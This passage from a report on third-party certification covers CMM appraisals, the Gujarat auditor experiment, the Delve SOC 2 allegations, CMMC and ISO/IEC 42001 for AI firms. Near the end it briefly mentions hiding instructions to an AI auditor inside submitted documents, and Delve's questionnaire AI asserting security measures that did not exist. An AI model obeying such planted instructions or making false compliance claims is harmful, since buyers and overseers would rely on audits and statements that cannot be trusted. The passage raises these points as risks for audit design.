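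Ending lifetime levels had a clearer effect. Appraisals surged in the third quarter of 2007, when the three-year limit came into force, and Wilson attributes the surge partly to companies renewing old ratings.

Appraisers did not always follow the new reporting rules. Hayes (2007) complained in *Appraisal Program Quality Report* that some reports on Level 4 and 5 organisations did not identify any process under statistical control, and others omitted the business goal that the process served. The institute wanted this information to stop appraisers from awarding high ratings for "trivial improvements".

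In at least one case, disclosure seems to have limited a misleading bid. In *Can I Update My Appraisal Results After Submission to the SEI?* (2008), a consultant describes a client that had bid for a contract requiring Level 3 in one type of product development, although its appraisal covered another. The client asked to reword the project descriptions in its published statement, and the consultant refused because the rules did not allow changes.

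Sampling took much longer to fix. According to *CMMI V2.0 Random Sample Generation*, almost all appraisals came to cover three projects because the quality staff said three when appraisers asked how many were enough. The CMMI Institute now owns the model, and its *Random Sample Generation Policy* (2025) describes the current rule, which took effect in 2019. The Institute draws the projects at random from a full list. The lead appraiser can reject two samples but must then accept the third or register a new appraisal.

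The right to reject samples could matter a lot if samples are small. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the projects ignore the process, a random sample of three has a 51 per cent chance of containing none of those projects. With three such samples to choose from, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one contains none. Larger samples would make the right to reject much harder to exploit.

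False certificates still circulated after the repairs. The CMMI Institute "frequently" heard of them, according to its *False CMMI Certification* (2018). They usually came from companies with no authority to appraise. Some firms had altered genuine certificates, and a few authorised appraisers lost their credentials for rating companies that nobody had appraised. Many of the reports came from people checking bids, especially when the bidder was missing from the register. Buyers who checked the register could now catch an invented level. The Institute's *Planning and Preparing* (2018) describes consultants who wanted Level 3 appraisals with only three days on site.

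The register is still incomplete because the CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Publication Policy* (2025) lets the company and its lead appraiser choose whether to publish a result. A supplier missing from the register may have a genuine but unpublished rating, or no rating. The institute advises buyers to ask bidders for their disclosure statement, findings report and performance report.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the CMMI Institute now enforces its rules. Its *Corrective Action Policy* (2025) lists inflating levels, guaranteeing levels and knowingly accepting false evidence among the violations the institute punishes. Its *Audit Policy* (2025) emphasizes Levels 4 and 5, but most audits are remote and the institute does not name the companies involved. No one appears to have tested whether suppliers rated under the stricter rules produce better software than those rated earlier.

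### Satyam

Satyam was one of the four companies that advertised "enterprise CMM 5". In March 2006 it announced that the whole company had reached CMMI Level 5. Oneindia's *Satyam bags SEI CMMI Level 5* (2006) reports, from Satyam's press release, that this followed ten assessments of 16 business units over 30 months. Those assessments support a company-wide claim better than a single appraisal of a few projects would.

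In January 2009 Satyam's accounts turned out to be false, and the Indian government dissolved its board. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2011) alleged that senior managers had overstated revenue, income and cash balances by more than $1 billion over five years, using more than 6,000 phony invoices and forged bank statements.

The fraud is not evidence that Satyam's software was bad, because a company's engineers can review their code carefully while its finance staff forge invoices. CMMI appraisers examine how teams develop software and do not check whether the company's cash exists. A customer that took Level 5 as a sign of a trustworthy company would have relied on a check the appraisers never made. Satyam's outside financial auditors were responsible for checking the accounts, and the SEC sanctioned them as well.

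## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Satyam paid the financial auditors whom the SEC later sanctioned, and software companies paid the appraisers who rated them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. It is hard to tell how much false certification this causes, because dishonest companies may seek out careless auditors, and some auditors would do poor work whoever paid them. To measure the effect, four economists changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, while leaving the companies as they were.

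### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that was strict on paper. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false readings. Plants that did not submit an audit risked closure.

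Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors reportedly charged as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

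The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the usual one. Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant could no longer dismiss an auditor or bargain over the fee. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

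In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants audited under the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point. The first two rows cover all pollutants and are derived from the study's estimates. The last two cover particulates in boiler smoke and count readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

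| Share of readings | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the particulate limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Just below the particulate limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new arrangement cut this to about five points. Auditors who made up readings seem to have favoured figures just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked odd or required better documents. They did this less under the new arrangement, but did not stop.

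The same audit firms reported more honestly when they had a reason to, so the result is not explained by better auditors being keener to join the new arrangement. Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new arrangement.

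### Why some plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

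Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution was above ten times the limit.

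Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every plant in the new arrangement got them at once. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money and still invent readings. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. An auditor assigned at random by the regulator will still skip measurements if the fee does not cover them.

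The result may not carry over to other industries, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors. It is still much stronger evidence than stories about corrupt appraisers, because the plants that kept the usual arrangement were chosen at random.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Technology companies that want to show they handle data securely also choose and pay their own auditors. In the United States they usually seek a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an independent opinion on the company's controls, such as who can open customer records and how staff respond to a break-in. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2026), these reports cover whether the controls are suitably designed and work effectively. A Type II report covers how they worked over a period, often several months. A SOC 2 report applies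 only to the controls and systems within its scope. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that it was never meant to guarantee security.

ISO 27001 is a management system standard like ISO 9001, but for information security. A certificate means an outside body has found that the company identifies its security risks, decides how to treat them and reviews the results as the standard requires. An AI integrator could properly hold both certificates and still sell an agent that gives dangerous advice, because neither certification involves testing the agent's answers.

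Zeltser, a chief information security officer, describes incentives behind SOC 2 that resemble those in Gujarat. The company decides which systems the report covers and selects the auditor, and auditors who work fast and keep clients happy win repeat business. In February 2026, accountants quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that pressure to produce reports quickly and cheaply might harm their quality. The following month, a scandal broke over one seller of fast compliance.

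### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023 by two students who left MIT, sold software that prepared start-ups for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other standards. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and claimed more than 1,700 customers. Customers could bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network.

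In March 2026 a writer using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for a former customer, accused Delve of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions. The accusations relied mainly on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to 575 files (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Of these, 494 were SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. The other 81 were ISO 27001 forms rather than certificates, so the leak contains much less evidence about ISO 27001 than about SOC 2.

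DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had identical tests and results, including the same missing word in the statement that "there no security incidents reported". The auditor's section in each of them also stated that no customer had left and no key role had changed significantly during the period. If each company had a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is less than two in a million. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own systems.

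Delve denied wrongdoing in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*. The table sets its main answers beside the allegations.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Whether the auditors tested anything |
| The reports were copies of one template | Customers adopt standard controls, so overlap is normal | Why the test results were identical too |
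| Delve supplied fake board minutes and other evidence | These were templates for customers to edit | How many customers edited them |
| The auditors were "certification mills" behind American shell companies | They are independent, accredited firms that other platforms use | Whether they met professional standards |

The case depends largely on what happened between the drafts and the final reports. Delve says that customers first edit a draft, and auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. If so, identical drafts would prove little about the finished audits. But this does not explain why the drafts already contained test results. DeepDelver also compared some drafts with the final reports customers had published and found the same text with a signature added. That comparison covered only a few companies that DeepDelver had chosen.

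Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, did not deny in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the spreadsheet was genuine. He said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet for a smear campaign. He also apologised, admitted that Delve "fell short" of its own standards as it grew, and said it was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touched audits. Delve offered customers free new audits. These steps are consistent with weak auditing, but a company might take them to calm its customers even if the allegations were false. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Delve's co-founder described as "parting ways".

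No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute that sets the standards for SOC 2, said it was looking into anonymous claims about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised to act against any members who had not followed professional standards and to refer unlicensed auditors to the authorities.

### How the case differs from Gujarat

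Even if every allegation is true, the Delve case cannot show that the choice of auditor caused the false reports, because there is no comparison group. It does suggest that the conflict of interest could be worse than in Gujarat, where an auditor who failed a plant risked losing that plant. An auditor who gets clients through a compliance platform could lose hundreds of them by annoying the company that runs it. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99 per cent of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns auditors to look closely at any deal with a tool provider that makes them financially dependent on the provider or limits their access to evidence.

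Some customers were also at fault. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. It published a web page listing security measures it did not have, and when Delve's software gave a potential client false answers about the company's security, staff "kept our mouths shut". Many large buyers never looked at the report, and buyers of CMM-rated software had been similarly incurious. Other large buyers asked DeepDelver's employer for evidence, such as the results of a simulated attack on its systems, and the company lost several deals because it had none.

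A company can have good security even if its audit is worthless. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) told clients that the company's controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a report from an auditor who tested nothing would not help clients distinguish Scape from a company with no controls.

### Which parts a private scheme could copy

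The owner of a certificate for AI integrators could copy several parts of the Gujarat design without changing the law. It already decides who may award its certificate, so it could also assign auditors to firms. It could collect the fees itself and pay auditors a flat rate. Random assignment might need limits, because an auditor who has never seen a medical system may miss its dangers. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

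Re-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could put the same instrument in the same pipe ten days later and expect a similar number. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether an integrator's staff "adequately" review incidents, so the scheme would need some findings that a second examiner can reproduce. At the invented claims firm, for example, the auditor could run 500 claims that the firm has never seen through the agent and record how many it wrongly refuses. A re-checker could repeat the test two weeks later, as long as the firm has kept the same version of the model available. If the supplier has replaced the model, a different result may come from the new model rather than from anything the auditor did.

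If findings are reproducible, the scheme could also pay auditors bonuses for accuracy. It should base the bonuses on agreement with the re-check, as the researchers did, because a bonus for every fault found would encourage auditors to invent faults.

A private scheme could not close a firm or cut off its electricity, as the regulator in Gujarat could do to a plant. Its strongest penalty is to withhold or withdraw the certificate, which matters only if buyers require it. A careless integrator could also switch to a more lenient scheme, whereas plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit an audit, though about 30 per cent of those in the study submitted none in a given year. Honest auditing in a voluntary scheme might therefore do more to distinguish careful integrators from careless ones than to improve their practices, unless large buyers agree on which certificates they will accept.

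Graded levels could help with one weakness in Gujarat, where plants just over the pollution limit had little reason to improve because the regulator rarely punished them severely. If buyers reward each higher level, integrators at every level have something to gain from better practice. But each added boundary also gives a lenient auditor another chance to move up a firm that falls just short.

### Who would pay for the pool

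Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show whether plants would have paid for honest audits. The obvious way to fund a private scheme is to charge every applicant the same fee. Suppose 500 integrators apply, a thorough audit costs $20,000, and the scheme re-checks 100 of them at $10,000 each. The total is $11 million, or $22,000 per firm, of which $2,000 pays for the re-checks.

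The cost of thorough audits may be the bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, the new fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. DeepDelver reports paying Delve $6,000 for a package covering both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and says the director of an audit firm offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours. An integrator whose customers accept a certificate from either kind of audit has little reason to pay $22,000 for the thorough one.

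Pooling the applicants' fees also shifts the conflict of interest from the auditor to the scheme's owner. An auditor no longer depends on any one firm, but the owner still earns more when more firms apply, and it might attract them by telling auditors to be lenient. Publishing its re-check results would make this harder for the owner to hide.

Buyers could fund the pool instead. They want accurate audits, but each would prefer that others pay, since a bank can rely on an audit that an insurer bought. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake. So investors can fund ratings, at least where they have a lot of money at risk. A government could also pay, since the public would share the benefit. Duflo and colleagues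 tentatively estimate the benefits of lower pollution in Gujarat at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI safety audits.

### False evidence and real checks

We can learn less about AI-generated evidence from the Delve case than the company's advertising of "AI-native" compliance might suggest. DeepDelver complained that the product contained hardly any AI and that most of the false evidence came from ordinary templates, which were already easy to copy without AI.

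AI could make copied evidence harder to detect. The AICPA responded to the growth of compliance platforms by telling the accountants who review audit firms to compare several SOC 2 reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, looking at one report is often not enough, because boilerplate can seem reasonable until the reviewer sees it twice. This check would catch reports like those in the leak, though perhaps not quickly, since firms in the peer review programme need a review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). But a language model can write 259 different sets of board minutes, each with plausible names, dates and disagreements, and a reviewer looking for repeated wording would find nothing wrong with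 them.

Delve's own tools show that AI can help produce false security claims or help identify weak evidence. Its questionnaire software answered about 70 per cent of one potential client's security questions, but it drew on policies that did not describe what the company did. As a result, it claimed security measures that did not exist, and did so much faster than a person could have. DeepDelver also found that the product's AI assistant judged the evidence on the platform insufficient more than half of the time. If that is accurate, the assistant applied a stricter standard than the auditors who passed every customer. Nobody had to act on its verdicts, so they made no difference.

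Real checking should become cheaper too, especially where an auditor can take evidence directly from a company's systems. Software can examine every employee's access rights instead of a sample of 20. Delve claims to run more than 600 automated tests, but DeepDelver says that most of Delve's connections to other systems were just places to upload screenshots. Screenshots are weaker evidence because a company can forge one in minutes, while faking the live behaviour of a system that an auditor tests without warning would be much harder.

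AI auditors would bring their own problems. An integrator could hide an instruction to the auditor in a document it submits, just as a fraudster could hide one in a repair invoice for the claims agent. An AI auditor could also share an underlying model with the agent, like the AI checkers that McDermid and colleagues warn about. Having people re-check a random sample of the audits would help catch both problems, provided the integrator doesn't choose or pay those people.

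No study appears to have measured whether AI has so far helped people fake evidence more than it has helped them check it. Auditors' incentives matter at least as much as how hard evidence is to fake or check. Auditors in Gujarat already had instruments that could measure pollution accurately, but many did not use them until someone other than the plant paid the auditors and checked their work.

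## Cybersecurity certification for American defence contractors

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 private companies and is one of the few buyers large enough to make a whole industry obtain a certificate. Like the CMM, its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began with a military buyer that could not tell good contractors from bad ones. The department created CMMC in 2020 and planned to make certificates a condition of winning contracts. In July 2026, it suspended the requirement for an outside assessment, four months before it would have applied to many contractors.

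### Contractors that vouched for themselves

The security rules are older than CMMC. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, traces them to 2016. Since then, a company that handles routine contract information has had to meet 15 security requirements. A defence contractor that handles "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, has had to meet 110. These include staff training, two-factor login and risk monitoring. For years the department largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

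Audits suggested that many contractors did not follow the cybersecurity rules. Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the defence secretary asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). FCW's *Defense contractors aren't securing sensitive information, watchdog finds* (2019) reports that the auditors found contractors did not consistently follow the rules. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

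The samples are small. Even if the ten research contractors had been chosen at random, the auditors would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding none that complied fully when about a quarter of all contractors did. A contractor that misses one of the 110 requirements is also in violation, so the number of violators doesn't measure how bad their security was. But the audits show that signing a contract was poor evidence that a contractor met the rules.

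Self-assessment can fail even when nobody lies. The Cyber AB, the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. Its *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. The Cyber AB blames a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a weakness to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance. The organisation would have little to do without outside assessments, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the explanation is plausible.

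The False Claims Act offers some deterrent, because it lets the government sue a contractor that knowingly makes false claims to get paid. The Cyber AB argues that this threat did not make self-assessments reliable. A lawsuit depends on someone discovering the problem and proving that the company knew about it or recklessly ignored it, which is harder when the self-assessment was honest but superficial.

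### Levels that the buyer assigns

The first version of CMMC had five levels. Contractors complained about its complexity, the number of requirements and the cost of outside assessments. The department announced a simpler version with three levels in November 2021 and finalised it in October 2024.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
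| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, or an accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related | Every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that needs the most protection | 134 | Government assessors | Every three years |

Contractors at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm each year that they still comply.

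CMMC works more like three pass-or-fail standards, each stricter than the last, and despite the name, its levels do not measure maturity in the CMM's sense. An organisation reached a higher CMM level by managing its work better. Under CMMC, the department decides which level a contract needs based on the sensitivity of the information involved, and a contractor that exceeds that level gains nothing on that contract.

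Buyers of AI systems could likewise require more demanding certification for riskier uses. An insurer might require little of a firm whose agent drafts letters and much more of one whose agent pays claims without human approval. This would spare low-risk integrators the cost of a demanding certificate, but it would give them less reason to improve.

For an outside assessment at Level 2, the contractor hires the accredited firm that assesses it, so CMMC does not remove the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed. However, each assessment firm must itself pass a Level 2 assessment by the government and put at least three certified assessors on every job. The assessors examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures.

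### Passing the duty down the supply chain

A prime contractor, which holds the contract with the department, often shares sensitive information with subcontractors. CMMC requires those subcontractors to hold a level that matches the information they receive. This requirement can reach a small machine shop that never deals with the department directly and would never buy a certificate to attract customers. Hackers may target such a shop because it holds valuable data or connects to larger networks.

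CSIS reports that prime contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve controlled information. The prime contractors worry that they might need to share some later, and they face legal risk if a subcontractor isn't ready. For example, a prime contractor could protect itself by demanding Level 2 from a workshop that makes plain brackets from public drawings, while the workshop pays most of the cost. A large buyer of AI systems would be similarly tempted to demand the highest certificate from every supplier.

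The department made this worse by marking controlled information inconsistently. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that contractors and defence officials called its marking practices a main difficulty. Companies that cannot tell which documents are controlled cannot easily tell which subcontractors need Level 2, so the cautious choice is to demand it from all of them.

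### The suspension of July 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases.

| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 2025 | Contractors assess themselves | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Outside firms assess many Level 2 contractors | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | The government assesses Level 3 contractors | Suspended |
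| IV | November 2028 | CMMC applies to all the contracts it covers | Suspended |

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Officials blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). The suspension also covers requirements that were already in use. An accompanying memo told officials to remove outside assessments from contracts and invitations to bid, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Contractors must still meet the underlying security rules, and the government still checks some of them.

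More than 1,100 organisations answered the department's request for comments. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said that over half supported the pause. The contractors facing the highest costs had the most reason to respond, so the responses are not a reliable measure of opinion across the industry. In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

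Davies defended the pause by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". She wants to replace assessments at a single point in time with continuous checks that keep pace with attackers. Her criticism of a three-year certificate is reasonable. But in the meantime most contractors are back to assessing themselves, also at a single point in time and with a worse record. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), who previously held Davies's job, opposed loosening the standard.

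### What it costs a small supplier

The department estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation and time. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimates much higher costs. Troutman (2026) reports them as up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

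The gap is large mainly because the department left out the cost of meeting the security rules, assuming that contractors already met them, as their contracts required. CSIS notes that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of fixing poor security. By the Small Business Administration's figures, about two thirds of the cost would remain even without an outside assessor. A firm that needs expensive security fixes to pass was probably not following the rules before. It still faces a new expense, because ignoring the rules cost it nothing while nobody checked.

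A firm's size matters as well as its honesty. A $102,000 assessment would cost about 5 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that earns $2 million, but only 0.05 per cent for one that earns $200 million. This weakens CMMC as a signal in Spence's sense, because certification may be cheapest, relative to revenue, for large firms rather than careful ones. A small, careful workshop might give up defence work while a large, careless manufacturer pays to fix its security gaps and stays in the market.

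New suppliers may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before they win their first contract. Contractors with fixed-price contracts must recover the cost through later bids. Officials say CMMC is driving small firms out of defence work, but the department's announcement gave no count of firms that had left.

The Cyber AB replies that about 80 per cent of the authorised assessment firms are small businesses and have met the same requirements. This shows that small firms can meet them, but cybersecurity specialists should find it easier than a metalworking shop would. Some of the would-be assessment firms failed too.

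Buyers could reduce the cost without lowering the standard. CSIS suggests government loans that firms repay over ten years, and points to grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon. The Cyber AB suggests that the government or prime contractors provide a secure computing environment for small suppliers to work in. The department has been developing such pilots. One had 75 participants by July 2025, a small number compared with 200,000 contractors.

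### Building an assessment industry to a deadline

In December 2025 CMMC had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026, according to the Cyber AB, it had more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates from outside firms since early 2025.

Whether 1,100 assessors were enough depends on how quickly contractors needed certificates. Suppose a tenth of the department's suppliers, or 20,000 companies, needed an outside assessment. Working in threes, the assessors would form about 366 teams. If the work were spread evenly over three years, each team would do about 18 assessments a year, which seems feasible. If all 20,000 companies wanted certificates in the first year, each team would have to do about 55, or more than one a week.

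The Coalition (2026), a group of government contractors, said the shortage was driving up prices. GAO had already criticised the department for not planning for it. Officials told GAO they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of checking contractors. The Cyber AB proposes using two assessors on simple jobs and replacing a government background check that takes several months.

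The department had persuaded private firms to train assessors by promising a market for assessments. The Cyber AB now warns that these firms could not survive another long pause while officials rewrite the rules. Even if they survive, investors may be slower to believe the next deadline. A mandatory scheme for AI integrators would need assessors with rarer skills, and would also struggle to attract investment if the buyer seemed likely to change or drop the requirement.

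MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 or were still working towards it despite the pause. The survey may have attracted contractors that were already committed to CMMC. Two other surveys, by the compliance vendors Kiteworks and CyberSheath, are less reassuring. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports that contractors had become more confident about their compliance, but their ability to prove it lagged.

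### Breaches and paperwork

No published study appears to show that certified contractors suffer fewer breaches. Most of the 2,000 contractors that already have a certificate either volunteered early or had a customer that demanded it, which creates a selection effect in any comparison with uncertified contractors. Phase II could have provided a useful test, because making certificates compulsory would have weakened that effect.

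Counting reported incidents could also mislead. CMMC requires contractors to keep and review security logs. A contractor that starts doing this may discover break-ins it would have missed, so its reported breaches could rise while its security improves. A better test would have specialists try to break into similar certified and uncertified contractors without warning their staff. The Cyber AB recommends adding simulated attacks to CMMC, but says many contractors now skip them because of the cost.

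The Cyber AB's own experience suggests that certification improves security but also adds paperwork. It found two-factor login the most useful control, and also valued limits on who can access what, monitoring, and prompt software updates. But it had to write long policies for controls that an assessor could have verified directly, and it carried out some exercises only to satisfy the assessment. These complaints are credible because the Cyber AB is CMMC's main defender.

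CMMC also addresses only the theft of the department's information, the harm the department first set out to prevent. Davies complained that it does nothing to help a manufacturer keep its production line running during a cyberattack. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements could still be unable to deliver parts during an attack.

### AI suppliers and frequent updates

Lawmakers working on the 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, were also interested in AI. Before the act was finished, McVay (2025), who advises contractors on CMMC, wrote that Congress clearly intended contractors to protect AI data better. AI suppliers have received little attention in the reform itself. None of the seven questions that the department put to industry in July 2026, as listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy, is about how to assess companies that supply AI.

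The rule on network changes would cause AI integrators particular trouble. A certified contractor that makes a significant change to its network must pay for another full Level 2 assessment, even if its certificate has years left. The Cyber AB says this discourages contractors from modernising their systems or improving their security. If a scheme for AI integrators treated each new version of the underlying model as a significant change, the invented claims firm might need several full assessments a year, and could save money by staying on an old version that fraudsters had learned to fool.

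If the scheme ignored model updates, however, the certificate could soon describe an outdated version of the agent. The Cyber AB proposes continuous monitoring between visits and "delta" assessments, in which the assessor examines only what has changed. For the claims firm, an assessor could check the re-test results for each new version and leave the full review of the firm's procedures until the certificate expires.

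## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates for AI firms

AI integrators can already obtain a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a pass-or-fail management system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems. A newer private scheme, AIUC-1, certifies AI agents. Its examiners also review a firm's procedures, but testers attack the agent to see how it behaves.

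### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO 27001. According to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, senior managers must approve an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The firm then sets objectives for its AI, assesses the risks, decides how to treat them, reviews its performance and corrects problems. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* notes that a firm with either of the older certificates can run one combined management system. Indian exporters with ISO 9001 had a similar head start on the CMM.

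The main addition is an assessment of how each AI system could affect people. In *Cyber security e AI*, a talk for the certification company DNV, Savini (2026) stresses that the standard exists to protect individuals, groups and society, not the organisation that adopts it. The CMM, by contrast, had no separate goal of preventing harm. Firms must consider misuse of a system as well as its expected uses. The invented claims firm would have to consider how a wrongful refusal would affect a family whose roof has blown off, and plan for fraudsters who send its agent doctored invoices.

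An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, which cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others affected, the use of AI, and relationships with suppliers and customers. According to RiskProfs, a firm selects the controls that fit its risks and justifies any it leaves out in a Statement of Applicability. A second annex explains how to carry out the controls, but Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* notes that firms may change or ignore this guidance. Two certified firms can therefore have quite different safeguards.

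The supplier controls are especially relevant to integrators because they require a firm to have a process for checking that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. The 1993 CMM had almost nothing on ready-made components, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can ask the claims firm how it decides whether to accept a new version of its supplier's model.

### How the audit works

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a firm hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. Auditors first check whether the firm has designed a system that covers the standard's requirements, then whether staff use it. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Auditdata, a software company in Copenhagen, received its certificate on 9 April 2026 and must have its first surveillance audit within a year (Auditdata, 2026). Between audits, only the firm's own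 procedures would catch a problem with a new version of a supplier's model.

Savini's account of where firms fall short suggests that the audit is more than a formality, at least at DNV. In the first stage, firms often copy their risk assessment from ISO 27001, so it covers threats to their information but not the ways their AI could fail. In the second stage, many have not connected the risks they identified to the stages of building and running each system, or have not chosen suitable measures for testing it. DNV sells these audits, so it has a reason to present them as demanding. But the copying is easy to believe, because a firm that already has one certificate will want to reuse its paperwork.

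ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It adds to an older standard for all bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) says the new standard is meant to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations working with AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is a new market. Savini counts 12 standards that an auditor needs in order to understand ISO/IEC 42001 properly, covering matters such as data quality and bias.
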